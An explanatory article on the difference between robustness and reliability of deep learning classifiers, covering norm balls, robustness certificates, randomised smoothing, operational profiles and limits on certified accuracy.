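# Robustness and Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers: Why Passing at Test Points Does Not Guarantee the Next Input

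## What is the difference between robustness and reliability?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a camera frame from a car "red light" or "green light". Deep learning classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that an automatic procedure tunes on examples with known labels. Engineers want to use them in vehicles and medical diagnosis, where a wrong label can hurt somebody.

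A classifier is robust at an input if small changes to that input don't change its answer. It is reliable if it will probably classify the next input correctly. A classifier can have either property without the other, though some papers use the two words almost interchangeably.

### A classifier on a square

The terms are easiest to learn from an example simple enough to draw. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a public challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility as its running example. The inputs are points in a unit square, and each point is either red or green, like a traffic light. The task is to train a classifier on a sample of points and then put an upper limit on the probability that it gets the next point wrong.

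The whole square is the input space, the set of all possible inputs. The true boundary is the line across the square where the correct label switches from red to green. The engineer never sees this line, but has a training set of dots with their colours. The training procedure adjusts the classifier until its answers match those dots. The trained classifier's answer switches at its own line, called the decision boundary. The two lines rarely coincide, and the classifier gets the inputs between them wrong.

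To find out how a classifier does on points it did not train on, the engineer holds back some labelled points, the test set, and counts its mistakes on them. The classifier usually does worse on the test set than on the training set. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) attribute part of a classifier's error to the training data being "only a sample of the input space" in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a working group of aerospace, railway and car engineers. Generalisation usually means how well performance on the training data carries over to new inputs.

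The same is true of images, although their space has too many dimensions to draw. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so it is one point in a 784-dimensional space. That space also has one or more true boundaries and a decision boundary.

### Robustness: a question about one neighbourhood

Whether a change is small depends on the norm, the rule used to measure its size. The norm ball of radius ε around an input contains every input within distance ε of it. One common norm, L2, is straight-line distance, and its ball on the square is a disc. Another, L∞, counts only the largest change to any single coordinate, and its ball on the square is a smaller square. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical L∞ radius of 0.031 for small colour photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. At that radius, all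 pixel values can change at once, each independently by up to about 8 of its 255 steps.

With f(x) for the classifier's answer at x, the definition of local robustness is short:

f is robust at x with radius ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives this same condition as what a verifier must prove. A verifier is a program that uses a mathematical argument to cover all the inputs in the ball, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of them.

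An adversarial example is an input in the ball that the classifier mislabels. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks the same to a human.

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, brings together four different questions that researchers ask about a norm ball. A made-up two-dimensional example shows how much the answers can differ. The classifier gets a test point right, and the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around that point is a square with sides of 0.2. The classifier's decision boundary cuts straight across one corner of the square, slicing off a right triangle whose two short sides measure 0.02. The true class boundary is nowhere near the square.

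- *Does an adversarial example exist in the ball?* Yes. Every point in the triangle is one.
- *What is the largest radius with no adversarial example?* Shrink the ball until its corner just touches the cut, and the answer is 0.09.
- *Which input in the ball has the worst loss?* Loss is the number that training tries to push down, and it grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. If it rises steadily past the boundary, the worst input is the very tip of the corner.
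- *What share of the ball fails?* The triangle has an area of 0.0002 and the ball 0.04, so the share is 0.5%, provided all points in the ball are equally likely.

By the first question, this point is not robust. By the fourth, its probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations that leave the answer unchanged, is 99.5%, or 199 in 200. Zhao regards the first three questions as the right ones for security, where somebody is looking for a perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth as more useful where nobody is. That seems right, though the fourth answer, unlike the first, depends on an assumption about how perturbations arise.

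The choice of norm matters just as much. In L2, where the ball is a disc, the nearest point of the cut is about 0.127 away, so the same test point *is* robust at radius 0.1. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore makes the norm and the radius part of the specification. The statement "this classifier is robust" omits most of what a reader would need to check it.

In high dimensions, a small change that causes an error can exist even when random changes of the same size very rarely cause one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced adversarial examples for deep networks. They trained three networks on halves of the MNIST training data, and each mislabelled about 2% of the test digits. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest distortion of each test digit that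 would change the network's answer. The error rate on the distorted digits was 100%, with an average change of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. With random noise of the same size, the error rate was only between 2.2% and 2.6%.

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could label 98% of new digits correctly when nearly every one of those digits had a misclassified input very close to it. They guessed that adversarial examples have extremely low probability, so a test set almost never contains one, but are spread densely, like the rational numbers, so one lies close to virtually every test case. They added that they did not know how often such inputs actually appear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded, more harshly, that networks with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that determine the correct label. Both explanations can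 be true, because a network that has learned the wrong concept may still label 98% of ordinary digits correctly if the wrong concept and the right one seldom give those digits different labels.

Most research on the robustness of deep networks follows from that 2013 result, but the general idea is older. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to histories that start the field in 2013. They date the first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a spam email past a simple learned filter while leaving the message readable.

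### Reliability: an average over inputs nobody has seen

The other idea, reliability, comes from software engineering. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) started from the problem that any serious program has far too many possible inputs to test, and that an input that works may differ by a single bit from one that fails. Testing some inputs therefore doesn't prove that the program will work on similar ones. Instead of seeking certainty, they asked how likely the program is to fail on the inputs people will actually give it.

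Answering that question requires a description of use. The operational profile provides one by specifying the inputs a program will meet and their relative frequencies. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, explained how to build a profile and use it to direct testing, so that the most-used operations get the most tests. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the concept to a 1987 book. Use belongs in the definition of reliability because, as Musa and Ackerman put it, "A piece of software that is never executed never fails."

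Zhao and colleagues carried this over to classifiers. Their measure is the probability of misclassification per input, or pmi:

pmi = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx, taken over the whole input space.

I(x) is 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile, a probability density that is high where inputs are common and close to zero where they are rare. Reliability is 1 − pmi. On the square, the profile is like one gram of sand spread unevenly over the surface, and the pmi is the weight of the sand on the slivers between the true boundary and the decision boundary. A wide sliver with no sand on it adds nothing to the pmi, so a thin one under a heap may account for nearly all the failures.

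The definition of local robustness contains a particular input and a radius, and it contains no frequencies and no correct labels. The definition of pmi contains frequencies and correct labels, and neither a particular input nor a radius. So the two are not a strict and a lenient version of one property. An engineer can settle the first, at least in principle, by examining one ball exhaustively. The second is an average over inputs that have not arrived yet, and examining a ball settles it only for whatever share of future inputs will land in that ball. (How many test inputs it takes to support a claim about pmi is a statistical question with its own literature.)

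*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers usually care about robustness in all the "relevant" balls, not in a single one. An operational profile would identify which balls are relevant. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) point out in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that only a constant classifier could be robust everywhere, so designers cannot avoid identifying the relevant balls by requiring robustness at every input. Any classifier that uses two labels has a decision boundary, and a very small change to an input right next to that boundary can change its label.

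### The classifier that always answers "dog"

A classifier can be completely robust and still unreliable. Zhao and colleagues describe a constant classifier that labels every input "dog". No perturbation changes its answer, so it is robust at every input, at every radius and in every norm, and a verifier would pass it. If one picture in ten shows a dog, its pmi is 90%.

Of the four questions about a norm ball, only the one about worst loss would reveal that a classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball, because loss compares the output with the correct label. The other three would not reveal the error if the output is compared with the classifier's own answer at the centre. Some papers make that comparison and others use the correct label, often under the same name. Zhao defines an adversarial example as an input in the ball that the classifier labels differently from the centre,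 while *From Approximation to Emergence* requires the classifier's label to differ from the true one. The two definitions agree when the classifier labels the centre correctly. But if it labels a cat as a dog throughout the ball, it is perfectly robust there by the first definition, while every input in the ball is an adversarial example by the second.

Astuteness is the term that removes the ambiguity. In the wording of Yang and colleagues, a classifier is astute at an input x with correct label y if it gives the label y everywhere in the ball around x. For a whole distribution of inputs,

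astuteness at radius ε = the probability, for a random x with correct label y, that f(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x.

Wang and colleagues had used the word "astute" a little earlier for the same combination of accuracy and robustness. The always-dog classifier is astute only at pictures of dogs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that robustness evidence cannot directly support a reliability claim unless someone has checked the prediction against the correct label. The dog classifier clearly supports this conclusion, because its output stays the same even when it is wrong. The definition of astuteness assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the ball, so it applies only to balls that do not cross the true boundary.

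Still, robustness and reliability are easy to confuse. Zhao gives a global measure, the average of probabilistic robustness over the distribution of inputs, and notes that some work calls it "reliability". The formula compares each perturbed input with the classifier's own answer, so the always-dog classifier would score a perfect 1.

Astuteness is related to reliability. Every input lies in its own ball, so a classifier that is astute at x is correct at x. If its astuteness under the operational profile is 97%, its pmi is at most 3%. This guarantee covers future inputs because astuteness is measured under the operational profile, and checking the rest of the ball adds nothing to it. With the radius set to zero, astuteness becomes plain accuracy on the same inputs, which is always at least as high as astuteness at a larger radius.

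Robustness and accuracy do not always rise together in trained networks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 image classifiers across seven datasets. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst perturbed inputs an attack can find, raised robustness to both attacks and random perturbations but lowered accuracy on the unperturbed test images. Methods aimed at random perturbations kept more of that accuracy but were less robust to attack. If the test images resemble what the classifier will meet in use, an engineer who picks the most robust model may well get one with a higher probability of misclassification per input (pmi).

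### One classifier, two uses

The profile sits inside the definition of pmi, so pmi can change while the classifier stays exactly as it was. Suppose a classifier mislabels 0.1% of the inputs in class A and 5% of those in class B. At a site where 90% of inputs belong to A and 10% to B,

pmi = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

At another site the classes arrive half and half, and

pmi = 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%.

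The error rate at the second site is more than four times the rate at the first. Both sites use the same classifier without retraining, so the decision boundary is the same and each input has the same robustness radius. A robustness report written for the first site would therefore be equally true at the second.

An ordinary accuracy test has the same problem, because it estimates pmi only for the mix of inputs in the test set. Zhao and colleagues note that developers normally collect balanced training data, with every category well represented, partly because they do not yet know the profile or because they expect it to change. A balanced test set would put this classifier's error at 2.55%. That is too high for the first site and much too low for a third site where nine in ten inputs belong to class B, and where the error would be 4.51%.

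The mix can also shift within a class, for instance towards night-time pictures, and then even the error rates of 0.1% and 5% are no longer constant. The profile had this kind of local effect on the square, because the mistakes clustered near the true boundary, around the middle, where inputs were also most frequent. Zhao and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 small cells and estimated how often the classifier was wrong in each. The plain average over the cells was 0.30%, and weighting each cell by the operational profile raised it to 0.49%. Both figures depend on how the team chose correct labels for cells that contained no data, but the increase came from the weighting alone.

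## What does a robustness result at a test point say about the next input?

A robustness result at a test point applies only to inputs inside a norm ball around that point. For image classifiers at the usual radii, hardly any new inputs are inside the ball, so the result rarely establishes what the classifier will predict for the next input.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every point within a distance R of an input x, where R is called the certified radius. Most certificates come from a verifier or from randomised smoothing.

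In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) ran a verifier, a tool that analyses a network's own arithmetic, on a prototype Airbus network. The network sorts pictures from taxiing aircraft into four classes (aircraft, vehicle, person and no object), and it labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). For each of those 1,145, the team checked whether noise of up to a stated size per pixel could change the label. Each run found such a change, proved that none existed, or timed out. A proof at one noise level also covers every lower level for the same image, and shortcuts of this kind let the team skip nearly 60% of the runs. But a proof for one image does not cover any other image, so a new image would need its own proof.

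A verifier's failure to certify a ball does not always mean that the ball contains an adversarial example. Some verifiers are exact, but many faster ones are conservative and may fail to certify a ball that contains none. The software can also be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certification programs could certify answers that were not robust, and wrote a replacement whose code they proved correct.

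Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works at any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a new one, g, from it. To label x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. If f gives that label to noisy copies with probability p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same label everywhere within L2 distance R of x, where

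R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on each pixel value, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If σ = 0.5 and 99% of noisy copies get the same label, R is about 1.16. A change of L2 size 1.0 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each on a scale of 0 to 255.

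The formula comes from the worst case for f. Moving x by a perturbation δ moves all its noisy copies by δ as well. In the worst case, f switches label along a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the probability of the original label falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This probability stays above one half, and the original label keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it from 100,000 noisy copies, and the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, as they would with the always-dog classifier, the bound on p is only about 0.99993 and the radius about 3.8σ. The certificate applies only to g, so the original network f may still have adversarial examples inside the ball.

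Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius R is the best possible. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p at x gives a g whose label changes. So the sampled probabilities at x do not determine g's label at any point outside the ball.

Suppose a tester has a certificate at x and has checked that the label at x is correct. The classifier will also label the next input correctly if that input falls in the ball and the true boundary doesn't cross the ball. The certificate guarantees nothing about inputs outside the ball. Similarly, *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) notes that robustness in one set of certified neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in neighbourhoods nobody examined. Only a constant classifier is robust everywhere, so, as *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points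 out, robustness at selected points can't amount to robustness at every input.

### How many new inputs land in a certified ball

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes, including 10,000 test images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. At the usual L∞ radius of 8/255, the ball around an image is a cube with sides of 16/255. It would take (255/16)^3072 such cubes, or about 10^3694, to fill the whole space. Certificates at all 10,000 test images would therefore cover at most about 10^−3690 of it.

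That number is less worrying than it looks, because nearly all of this space is coloured static that no camera will produce. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) consider only the region near realistic inputs, which they model as a sheet with few dimensions inside the pixel space. They prove that the balls around any fixed number of sample points fill a share of this region that approaches zero as the number of pixels grows. For a flat ten-dimensional sheet in 3,072 dimensions, their formula gives a share of at most about 4 parts in a trillion.

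But in that example, the sample points are dense enough for the balls to contain every point of the sheet. If inputs always fell exactly on the sheet, the certificates would cover all of them while filling practically none of the volume around it. This matters little to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell because they are concerned with attackers, who can push an input off the sheet. But it matters a great deal for reliability, which depends on the probability that the next input is covered, and that probability can't be calculated from volume.

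The way to find out is to draw fresh inputs from the operational profile and count how many fall inside any certified ball. Let q be the probability that the next input does. If 10,000 independent draws all miss, the largest q that remains plausible is the one for which such a run of misses has a 5% chance:

(1 − q)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 0.0003.

So with 95% confidence, the certificates cover at most about 0.03% of future inputs, and any claim about the rest needs other evidence.

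Yang and colleagues published measurements that come close to this count, though for another purpose. They gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label and measured the L∞ distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. Nine in ten training images have a different label from any given test image, so this is usually the distance to the nearest training image overall. The smallest of the 10,000 distances was 0.098 and the average was 0.475, against a usual radius of 0.031. This method would miss a test image inside some training image's ball at most one time in ten, which loosens the bound on q only from 0.030% to 0.033%. The 50,000 training images also give five times as many balls as the test set would.

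The same experiment gave similar results for MNIST and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The smallest distance was 0.290 in MNIST, where the usual radius is 0.1, and 0.102 in SVHN, where the usual radius is 0.031. In Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the smallest distance was zero because the set contains duplicates.

A much larger count is available for L2 distance. CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, a collection of 79.3 million small pictures from the web. To keep test images out of training data taken from Tiny Images, *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) removed every picture within L2 distance 3.0 of a test image, plus some lookalikes from further away. For CIFAR-10 this came to about 24,000 pictures, or 0.03% of the collection, probably including the test images themselves. A radius of 3.0 is generous, since it takes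 in the whole L∞ ball of radius 8/255, whose corners are only 1.74 from its centre in L2. But Tiny Images covers far more subjects than CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the share could be higher for new pictures of those ten.

Larger balls would contain more inputs, but many of them would show something different from the test image. An earlier team used a cutoff of about 7.8 instead of 3.0, which removes nearly 14 million pictures, almost none of them true duplicates. Many are close to a single colour, which puts them near a test image in pixel distance even though they don't show the same thing. A classifier that kept one label across balls that size would probably mislabel many of these pictures.

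Near-duplicates are the exception, because results at one input are a good guide to another that nearly repeats it. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a trained network to find the most similar training image for each CIFAR test image, then inspected the pairs by eye. They also looked for duplicates within the test set. They found a duplicate in the training or test set for 3.25% of test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. On the CIFAR-10 test images with a duplicate in the training set, a standard network made no mistakes, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the full test set. For CIFAR-100, the error rate was 2.9% on the test images with a duplicate in the training set and 26.1% on the full test set.

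Most of these pairs show the same photograph with a shift, a rescaling or a change of colour. Such edits look minor but can change individual pixels a lot. Since the smallest distance in the random-label experiment was 0.098, even CIFAR-10's near-duplicates seem to lie outside the usual balls. CIFAR-100 also has some exact duplicates, and any ball around one of these images contains its duplicate.

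How often near-duplicates occur probably depends on the application. Barz and Denzler expect them to be rare in real applications, but a fixed camera above a conveyor belt may produce almost the same frame all day, and certificates might cover a large share of its inputs. Measuring that share requires inputs from the application itself.

### The gap between classes

Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to know how far apart images of *different* classes are. If a dog image and a cat image differed by less than the perturbation radius, no classifier could be both robust and accurate on them. The table gives the smallest L∞ distances they found between images with different true labels.

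| Dataset | Closest test–training pair | Closest pair within the training set | Usual ε | Smaller distance as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

The measurements exclude a handful of images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, the smallest distance between differently labelled images is more than 2ε, so balls of the usual radius ε around two such images never overlap.

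They derive an existence theorem from this. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier labels each input with the class of the nearest image. An image moved by up to r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so its own class remains at least as near as any other. The classifier is therefore correct throughout the ball of radius r around every image, which means its astuteness, as defined in the previous section, is 1.

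The classifier in the theorem needs access to every possible image in each class, including those nobody has photographed yet. With only the training images to compare against, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, and the guarantee no longer covers new inputs. The random-label figures show that the nearest training image would be little help. The average CIFAR-10 test image was 0.479 from the nearest training image of another class, and 0.475 from the nearest one with a different random label. So a typical new image is about fifteen radii from its nearest neighbour, and the wrong classes are hardly any further away than the right one.

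Yang and colleagues say that their measurements on finite datasets do not imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution, but the measurements do show that a robust and accurate classifier is possible. To check that a neural network could be one, they trained networks on data that included the test images. On CIFAR-10, this gave 100% accuracy, and 99.99% under attack.

Without that unfair advantage, the results were very different. A CIFAR-10 network they trained adversarially stayed correct under attack on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of the test images, although both sets came from the same collection. These figures come from attacks, not proofs, so the true ones may be lower. Still, this seems to be the most direct evidence on the question.

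### Two readings of "certified accuracy"

Papers usually summarise certificates as certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, one of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at L2 radius 0.5 and a plain accuracy of 67%.

The 49% is a good statistical estimate of an average. It comes from 500 test images, so the sampling error is about four percentage points either way. If future images come from the same distribution as the test images, about 49% of them will get a correct answer that no perturbation within the radius can change. Like astuteness, the 49% is also a lower limit for reliability, but the 67% estimates reliability directly.

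Other measures work the same way. Mu and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, estimate the probability that a randomly drawn input has adversarial examples in less than one ten-thousandth of its neighbourhood. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, they put this probability at 84% or more, although attacks on that network failed only 1.25% of the time. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, draw inputs from a program that describes which inputs are meaningful instead of from a fixed test set, so their estimate depends on how well the program matches real use.

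An average also applies only to the trained network it was measured on. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. Each network was then tested on 100 images with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. At a radius of 0.007, it certified 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points across networks. Retraining a network can therefore change its certified accuracy greatly, even if its test accuracy barely changes.

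They also split the 100 images into halves to see whether the networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The MNIST networks did, but for a set of Mars photographs the correlation fell as low as 0.31. The low correlation may partly reflect the small sample. With 50 images, chance alone can move a network's share by about seven points, and the Mars networks differed by only 5 to 12 points.

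Certified accuracy is not a guarantee for a single new input, because each certificate covers only a ball around a test point, and the new input is almost certainly outside all of these balls.

One remedy is to compute a new certificate for each input, as some classifiers do. The networks in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) have an upper limit on how fast their output scores can change as the input changes. If the top score leads by more than the scores could shift within radius ε, the network returns its label. Otherwise it abstains. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute a similar threshold in advance, the smallest lead above which a given perturbation can never change the label of any input. When they estimated this threshold from dataset images instead, the estimate was on average about nine times lower than what their verifier could prove necessary. The dataset images therefore made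 the network look much safer than it was, though the inputs that set the true threshold may be noise that never occurs in use.

Both methods can be applied to the next input, but they prove only that the classifier's answer there is stable. They can't prove that it is correct, because nobody has supplied the correct label. The always-dog classifier, for example, would never need to abstain, even when its answer is wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the smoothing certificate to rate attacks, and treats an attack as stronger when the certified ball around the misclassified input is larger.

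Certified accuracy does not measure how often inputs with a certificate are misclassified, because it counts only inputs that are both certified and correctly classified. Suppose 600 of 1,000 test inputs get a certificate and 540 of those are classified correctly. Certified accuracy is 54%, and about one in ten new inputs with a certificate will be misclassified. Certified accuracy would also be 54% if only 540 inputs had got a certificate and all of them were classified correctly, but then very few new inputs with a certificate would be misclassified. The lack of a certificate may still be a useful warning if certified answers are right more often than the rest, but checking this requires labelled inputs and a count of the mistakes.

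## Can a classifier be robust and still wrong?

A classifier can be robust and still wrong in two ways. First, it may give the same wrong label to a whole region of the input space, so every norm ball inside that region passes a robustness check. Second, the ball may be so large that it crosses the true boundary between classes. The correct label then changes inside the ball, so a classifier that is robust over the whole ball must mislabel some of the inputs in it.

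### One wrong label over a whole region

Any classifier with a misplaced decision boundary has the same problem as the always-dog classifier, on a smaller scale. Suppose the correct label on the unit square switches from red to green along a vertical line at 0.55, and the classifier's answer switches at 0.50. The classifier mislabels every point in the strip between the two lines. A robustness check with radius 0.01 fails only at points within 0.01 of the classifier's own line, so four-fifths of the strip passes. The check also fails between 0.49 and 0.50, where the classifier is right.

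Much larger regions of error can arise when the training data contain a shortcut. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) created one in MNIST by adding to each training digit a single bright pixel whose position revealed the class. A standard network made no errors on these images but mislabelled 73.8% of test digits that lacked the pixel. When they instead used background textures as the shortcut and then shuffled the textures, the error rate was 87.8%. They attribute these errors to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It falls as the network gives more probability to the right label, so once one feature is enough to predict the label, using others does not lower the loss.

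A cruder classifier could use only the planted pixel and answer "zero" if none of the possible positions is brighter than 0.5. It would be right on every image with the pixel, and no L∞ change below 0.5 would alter its answer. On digits without the pixel, it would be just as robust but wrong about nine times in ten.

### A ball that crosses the true boundary

A classifier is excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct label changes. Jacobsen and colleagues looked for such changes using a network that can run backwards. An ordinary image classifier keeps only one score per class. Theirs turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, uses a few of them as class scores and keeps the others, so running it backwards on the full list reconstructs the image exactly. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another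 and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first.

The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to that of some common networks of the time. A search procedure also found similar images for an ordinary network. Part of the problem seems fixable. When the reversible network was also trained to leave no information about the label in its leftover numbers, its error rate on digits without the planted pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%.

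These experiments put no limit on how far an image could change, so they don't show that anything goes wrong inside a norm ball. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) added the limit. Its simplest example is an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, using a threshold of 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white already, so L∞ changes of almost 0.5 rarely affect the classifier's answer. But changes of that size can also make a 1 look like a 4 to a person, and the original and altered images are identical after the conversion.

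*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports the fullest test of whether small changes to an image can change the label people give it. The team took 100 random MNIST test digits. For each one, an algorithm found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for a small rotation or shift, and made the original look more like it, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One team member also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. The team counted a label as changed if at least 70% of these people agreed on a new one.

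By that standard, the label changed for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones. With a limit of 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%. All the judges agreed on 98 out of 100 untouched digits.

The team then tested the 0.4 images on a network with a certificate, a proof that it would give at least 87% of MNIST test digits their test-set label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatic images, but it agreed with the people on only 63%. On the handmade images it agreed with them on 12%, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. We would expect these figures from a network that hardly ever changes its answer, since people kept the original label on roughly 63% of the automatic images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the original label stays right under any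 change of up to 0.4 per pixel.

In the class-separation measurements, the closest differently labelled MNIST images were 0.737 apart, yet changes of 0.3 or less turned some digits into different digits. The distance between images in a dataset doesn't show where the true boundary between classes is, because the dataset leaves out many images in the gap that people can label.

Undefended networks did better on the altered digits than adversarially trained ones. Among the images altered within a limit of 0.3 that people now labelled differently, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none. These samples are small, because the automatic attack at 0.3 succeeded on only 21 digits. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, and those trained at larger radii agreed with people less often.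 Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, though networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

Such a network can score well on ordinary test digits because MNIST is a tidy dataset, in which some features that have little to do with a digit's identity happen to predict it. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8, and it remains so under noise of 0.4 per pixel. A network can be very robust by using such features.

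A better measure of distance would help, but finding a perfect one is no easier than the original classification problem. Suppose a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Then labelling each new image by its nearest neighbour would never fail, so finding such a distance would solve the classification problem.

It isn't clear how much this matters for reliability. Half-grey digits designed to sit between two classes may never turn up in use, and would then add nothing to the pmi. The usual radii for photographs, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, are also smaller relative to what people notice. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and an example in which a change of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain. Most photographs therefore probably have one correct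 label throughout the ball, but a verifier cannot confirm this for any particular photograph.

### When the correct label is uncertain

Some ordinary digits already lie close to the true boundary between classes. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined cases where the verifier α,β-CROWN had found a change of at most 0.03 per pixel that altered a network's answer. In some of them the new answer was defensible, as with a 0 that could also pass for a 6. Checking by hand, they counted 79 such cases out of 695 for an MNIST network, or 11% (they state 12.86%), and 35 out of 615 for a CIFAR-10 network, or 5.7%. Counting every altered answer as a fault therefore makes a network look worse than it is.

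An ambiguous input may have no single correct label, only probabilities. If 70% of the animals that produce a certain blurry picture are cats and 30% are dogs, the best possible answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all inputs is called the Bayes error:

Bayes error = the average over x of 1 − maxₖ p(k | x),

where p(k | x) is the probability that input x belongs to class k. No classifier can have a lower error rate than this.

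*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) extends the idea to robustness. A classifier that is robust and right at x gives x's label to every point in the ball around x. So a classifier's robust accuracy cannot exceed its plain accuracy on a blurred version of the data, in which each input moves to a random point in its own ball and keeps its label. Blurring mixes the classes near their boundaries and cannot lower the Bayes error, because the largest of several averages is at most the average of the largest values. On Chan, a two-dimensional test problem, blurring with a radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%.

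They then subtract from 100% the share of blurred inputs that lie too near a boundary for any classifier to be robust and, for the remaining inputs, the chance that even the best answer is wrong. For CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255, this gives an upper limit of 67.49% on robust accuracy. The best certified accuracy they report is 62.84%, from 2023, up from 53.89% in 2017. If the limit is right, certified training can improve on this by at most 4.65 percentage points.

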